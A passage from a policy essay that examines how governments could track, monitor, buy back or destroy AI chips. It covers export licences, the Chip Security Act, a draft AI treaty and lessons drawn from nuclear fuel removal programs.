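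After a chip is sold, the rule applies only when the chip moves or changes hands. Sending it on to China from another country, or transferring it to a new user within China, still needs a licence that the bureau presumes it will refuse. An owner who keeps the chip needs no licence. If a buyer in Shanghai breaks a promise, Washington can punish the exporter or refuse the next licence, but the rule gives it no right to have the chip returned.

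Taken literally, American export rules require a licence for a private owner in China to sell American-designed chips to a Chinese state facility. The US government would therefore have to write an exception before China could legally buy back chips that the US wanted off the market.

A treaty could supply the missing right to take chips back. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the governing council can order a country that breaks the rules to give up AI hardware, whoever made it. A simpler change would be to add a return clause to future sales contracts, with a price formula and a list of events that trigger a return. Buyers would pay less for chips on those terms, and some would turn to Chinese suppliers. The clause would not cover chips already installed, because the United States sold them without one.

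### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a bill that would add tracking to these controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By late August, it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026). It was not yet law on 4 December, when Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include it in the defence bill and would release the text within days.

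*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the House defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips for data centers. The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it to a new user abroad. The mechanism could be a regular audit, a trusted company's written confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, or the location check by timed signals described earlier. The final wording may differ from this text.

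The bill would only partly cover chips already sold. A chip that left the United States in 2024 and stays with the same owner would need no mechanism. The department could still check who owns it and where it is, because that power covers any chip that "has been exported". But the duty to give the department this information covers people involved with chips "being exported" or transferred, so a foreign owner who just kept a chip might not have to provide it.

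The bill's main value to a buyback would be the record it lets the department keep of each exported chip's location and current user. It does not direct the department to cover chips inside the United States, which has about 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 by Epoch AI's estimate, or to require off-switches or changes to hardware. It also has no provisions for surrendering chips or paying for them.

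The quality of that record would depend on staff and technology. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version of the bill approved in March would require ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. If 28% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is outside the United States, each employee would be responsible for about 560,000 of them, in addition to writing the rules and processing licences.

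The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

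A simpler weakness is that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). An owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive, or borrow chips to replace missing ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the IAEA uses short-notice inspections for the same reason. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the regulations.

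### How the other features carry over

The order of replacement and removal matters as much for chips as it did for reactors. A reactor operator wants qualified low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel before giving up the old core, and a laboratory will want working computing power before giving up its servers. Replacing the servers with an account at a monitored data center lets the laboratory keep working and eliminates an unmonitored cluster, whereas installing new chips on site would only upgrade that cluster at government expense. The account has to be running, with the laboratory's data on it, before the servers are collected.

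Taking the most dangerous stock first was difficult even for uranium, because the removal program often took what willing sellers offered. For chips, danger depends mostly on cluster size. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website suggest one possible schedule, in which owners would have ten days to declare and centralize data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another thirty days for those above 10,000. The notes concede that stages give a state more time to hide chips, but defend the approach by comparing it to the 1963 test ban, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Payment is most useful for smaller clusters, since inspectors can find the largest ones and monitor them in place, which leaves governments little need to buy them.

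Transport is the easiest feature to copy. Sixteen H100s, the draft treaty's threshold for a cluster, fit in two servers weighing about 130 kg each, so two people with a van could collect them. But owners can make money from working chips, unlike spent fuel, so free removal alone won't persuade them to give the chips up.

Conversion has no good counterpart for chips yet. A software update could add tracking to some chips already in use, and Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with security patches to give owners a reason to install it. But they acknowledge that owners could decline the update, and that current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a capable government. Low-enriched uranium doesn't depend on its owner's cooperation in this way.

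The last feature, declaring a country cleared, fails because the total is unknown. But a chip agency could make a weaker claim, as the IAEA does for many countries when it concludes only that declared material is still in peaceful use. The IAEA says it has found no sign of undeclared material only where it has wider access and has finished a longer evaluation. A chip agency could report that every declared cluster was accounted for, but it would need years of access and records before it could say it had found no sign of undeclared ones.

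### Monitoring chips where they stand

A government that mainly wants to stop secret training may not need to buy many chips. The draft treaty would leave most large data centers in place, fitted with tamper-evident seals and physical barriers, and move small clusters to shared sites. Under Appendix D.2, owners keep their chips and may still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. For clusters between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, the appendix has only a general rule that chips must move if nobody can secure the building.

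Plan A, which *AI 2040* recommends, also keeps chips working, in licensed data centers that the American and Chinese governments can both audit. Either scheme avoids most of the problems of buying chips. The government doesn't have to settle a price for 15 million H100-equivalents, owners keep their income, and lenders keep their collateral.

The first objection is that the monitoring technology isn't finished. The notes to the companion treaty rely on estimates by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop if it has to resist a government that cheats but fears getting caught. Less secure versions might be ready in months. The institute's optimistic guess is that refitting existing chips might then take another one to two years, provided governments already know where the chips are. The more secure version would therefore take three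 to seven years to develop and install, by which time many of today's chips will have worn out.

Until then, the draft treaty would rely on human inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, which is expensive but uses existing methods. In the draft's illustrative timetable, the United States and China test their monitoring methods on each other's sites before the formal agreement takes effect. Relying on inspectors seems reasonable for a few hundred large buildings, but much less so for thousands of small ones.

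A second objection is that chips under monitoring are still there if a government changes its mind. Chinese companies openly own about 1 million H100-equivalents. Suppose Beijing expelled the inspectors and used them all for one training run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit. At the speed the draft assumes, the run would take

10^27 ÷ (10^6 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds,

or a little under twelve days. In practice it would take longer, because the chips are in many buildings with different owners. But even a delay of several months would be short compared with the two to four years it takes to build a chip factory. The United States has far more chips and could move faster. Under Plan A the monitored stock also keeps growing, so the time needed would fall every year.

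North Korea's plutonium shows how sealed storage can fail. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor program and left about 8,000 spent fuel rods at Yongbyon in sealed storage, with IAEA inspectors watching. The rods were meant to leave the country later. The seals held for eight years, but at the end of 2002 North Korea broke them and expelled the inspectors. Everyone knew at once, but the rods were still in North Korea, and the next year it announced that it had extracted the plutonium. It tested a bomb in 2006.

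The draft treaty's rules for suspicious sites may not be quick enough for such a case. A country has 24 hours to let inspectors in after the governing council calls for a special inspection, and no country has to accept more than twenty a year. The council must also decide by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft's main protection is the threat that other governments would respond, even by attacking the data centers.

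### The case for dismantling

Destroying chips deals with both objections. Inspectors need no new technology to watch chips being shredded, and they only have to do it once for each chip. A government that later wanted to resume would need new chips, and if it had no advanced factories of its own, its rivals could refuse to sell it any. Thieves, coup leaders and companies looking for a loophole couldn't use the destroyed chips either. A twelve-day margin looks reckless if you think, as the institute behind the draft does, that a single forbidden training run could end in human extinction.

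The institute nonetheless prefers monitoring. In its notes, the institute calls centralization the only feasible option at present "short of physically destroying" the world's stock of chips. One aim of the draft is to let people keep using today's AI, and destruction would end much of that use. Compensation would also cost hundreds of billions of dollars by the earlier estimates.

Partial dismantling also achieves little. If China destroyed half its chips, the run of 10^27 operations would take 23 days instead of 12. To stretch the run to a year, China would have to destroy around 97% of the chips its companies openly own and keep no more than about 32,000 H100-equivalents. It would presumably do so only if the United States cut its own stock to a similar size, which would mean destroying more than 99% of the chips on American soil.

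Deep cuts would also make hidden chips more important. If both countries cut to 32,000 chips, a secret cluster of 30,000 would almost match either country's entire legal stock. Dismantling therefore depends more on a complete search than monitoring does.

Monitored chips can still be destroyed later. The notes list this as an advantage of gathering chips together, and inspectors could also check that dangerous ones stay switched off. As long as a host government cooperates, it makes sense to monitor first, because shredding is irreversible. That argument is weakest for a country likely to withdraw, since the option to destroy its chips ends when the inspectors leave. Moving that country's chips abroad early would be safer, as it would have been for the fuel rods at Yongbyon.

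### An offer for small clusters

Public money is probably best spent buying the chips that neither approach handles well. A government that has joined an agreement like the draft treaty could offer to buy chips from owners of clusters between 16 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, and from anyone with broken chips or old ones that technicians can't refit.

New chip production has to be controlled before the buyback offer opens, so that dealers can't restock. This follows the example of the uranium suppliers, who had restricted HEU exports before most of the removals. The January 2026 rule made it easier to sell H200s to China, while a companion to the Chip Security Act would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. Neither measure would track every new chip to a known building.

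Owners would then declare their chips, including serial numbers, locations, and any loans or leases. A country that accepts full IAEA inspections starts the same way, with a report on all its nuclear material. When South Africa filed its report in 1991, inspectors spent about two years checking it against old production records. For chips, inspectors would use the designers' sales records. Anyone who declared on time would be safe from prosecution based on the declaration. Only chips sold before a cut-off date would qualify for the buyback, so that nobody could buy chips just to sell them to the government.

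The obvious way to cheat is to split 64 chips among five addresses under different people's names. The draft's definition covers any set of chips above the limit, networked or not, but inspectors would have to discover that the five holdings were one set. Many owners of smuggled chips would also not come forward, whatever they were promised.

The prices below use the earlier illustrative values for an H100, and the other amounts are guesses for the sake of the example.

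| What the owner has | What the government offers | What happens to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Working H100, owner keeps it | Free transport and electricity, about $1,000 a year | Runs at a monitored site, with remote access for the owner |
| Working H100, owner sells it | Market price, between $16,600 and $34,400 | Runs at a monitored site, and the government rents it out |
| Old working chip that can't be refitted | Its remaining earnings, perhaps $2,400 | Certified destruction |
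| Broken H100 that a workshop could repair | Market price less the cost of repair | Certified destruction |
| Broken chip beyond repair | Scrap value and a small fee | Certified destruction |

The electricity figure is based on an H100 using 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the building, and a power price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Four years of free electricity would cost less than a quarter of the lowest purchase price. The old chip in the table earns 20 cents an hour after running costs for two more years, with the same 80% use and 10% discount rate.

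Like the Russian uranium contract, the schedule ties prices to a market, but it would have to average published rents over a much shorter period, perhaps a month. Staff would also test each chip so owners couldn't sell faulty ones at the full price. A sudden rise in rents could still leave the offer too low until the average caught up.

The draft treaty would buy broken chips at a reduced price, but repair shops would bid for them too. If a workshop can fix an H100 for $3,000 and sell it for $16,600, it can pay up to $13,600 for a broken one. A government offering a few hundred dollars would collect only the chips that no workshop wanted.

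For most small owners, hosted access should be the main offer. It combines the nuclear programs' guarded sites with their rule of supplying a replacement first. Owners would keep title to their chips and whatever the chips earn. If clusters of this size held 1% of the world's stock, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, free electricity for those chips would cost about $200 million a year, while buying them outright would cost between $3.3 billion and $6.9 billion. But the hosts would need about 280 megawatts of capacity, and the notes to the companion treaty warn that governments might have to build new data centers before they could centralize everything. Owners with secrets, such as a defense contractor or a start-up with a valuable model, may not trust the site's staff.

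Certified destruction would be for chips that aren't worth hosting. A useful standard is the IAEA's rule that inspectors can stop tracking nuclear material once it is "practicably irrecoverable". For a chip, that means matching the serial number to the declaration, then shredding the processor and its memory in front of a witness, so that nobody can salvage parts for repairs. The most likely fraud is a worthless board with a copied serial number. It looks much like a dead H100, so staff would have to examine the silicon before paying.

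At the end of the buyback, the government could publish how many chips owners had declared, how many were at monitored sites and how many it had shredded. It should also publish how many chips appear in sales records but owners never declared. Some of those would have worn out or gone abroad years earlier, and investigators could try to trace the rest.
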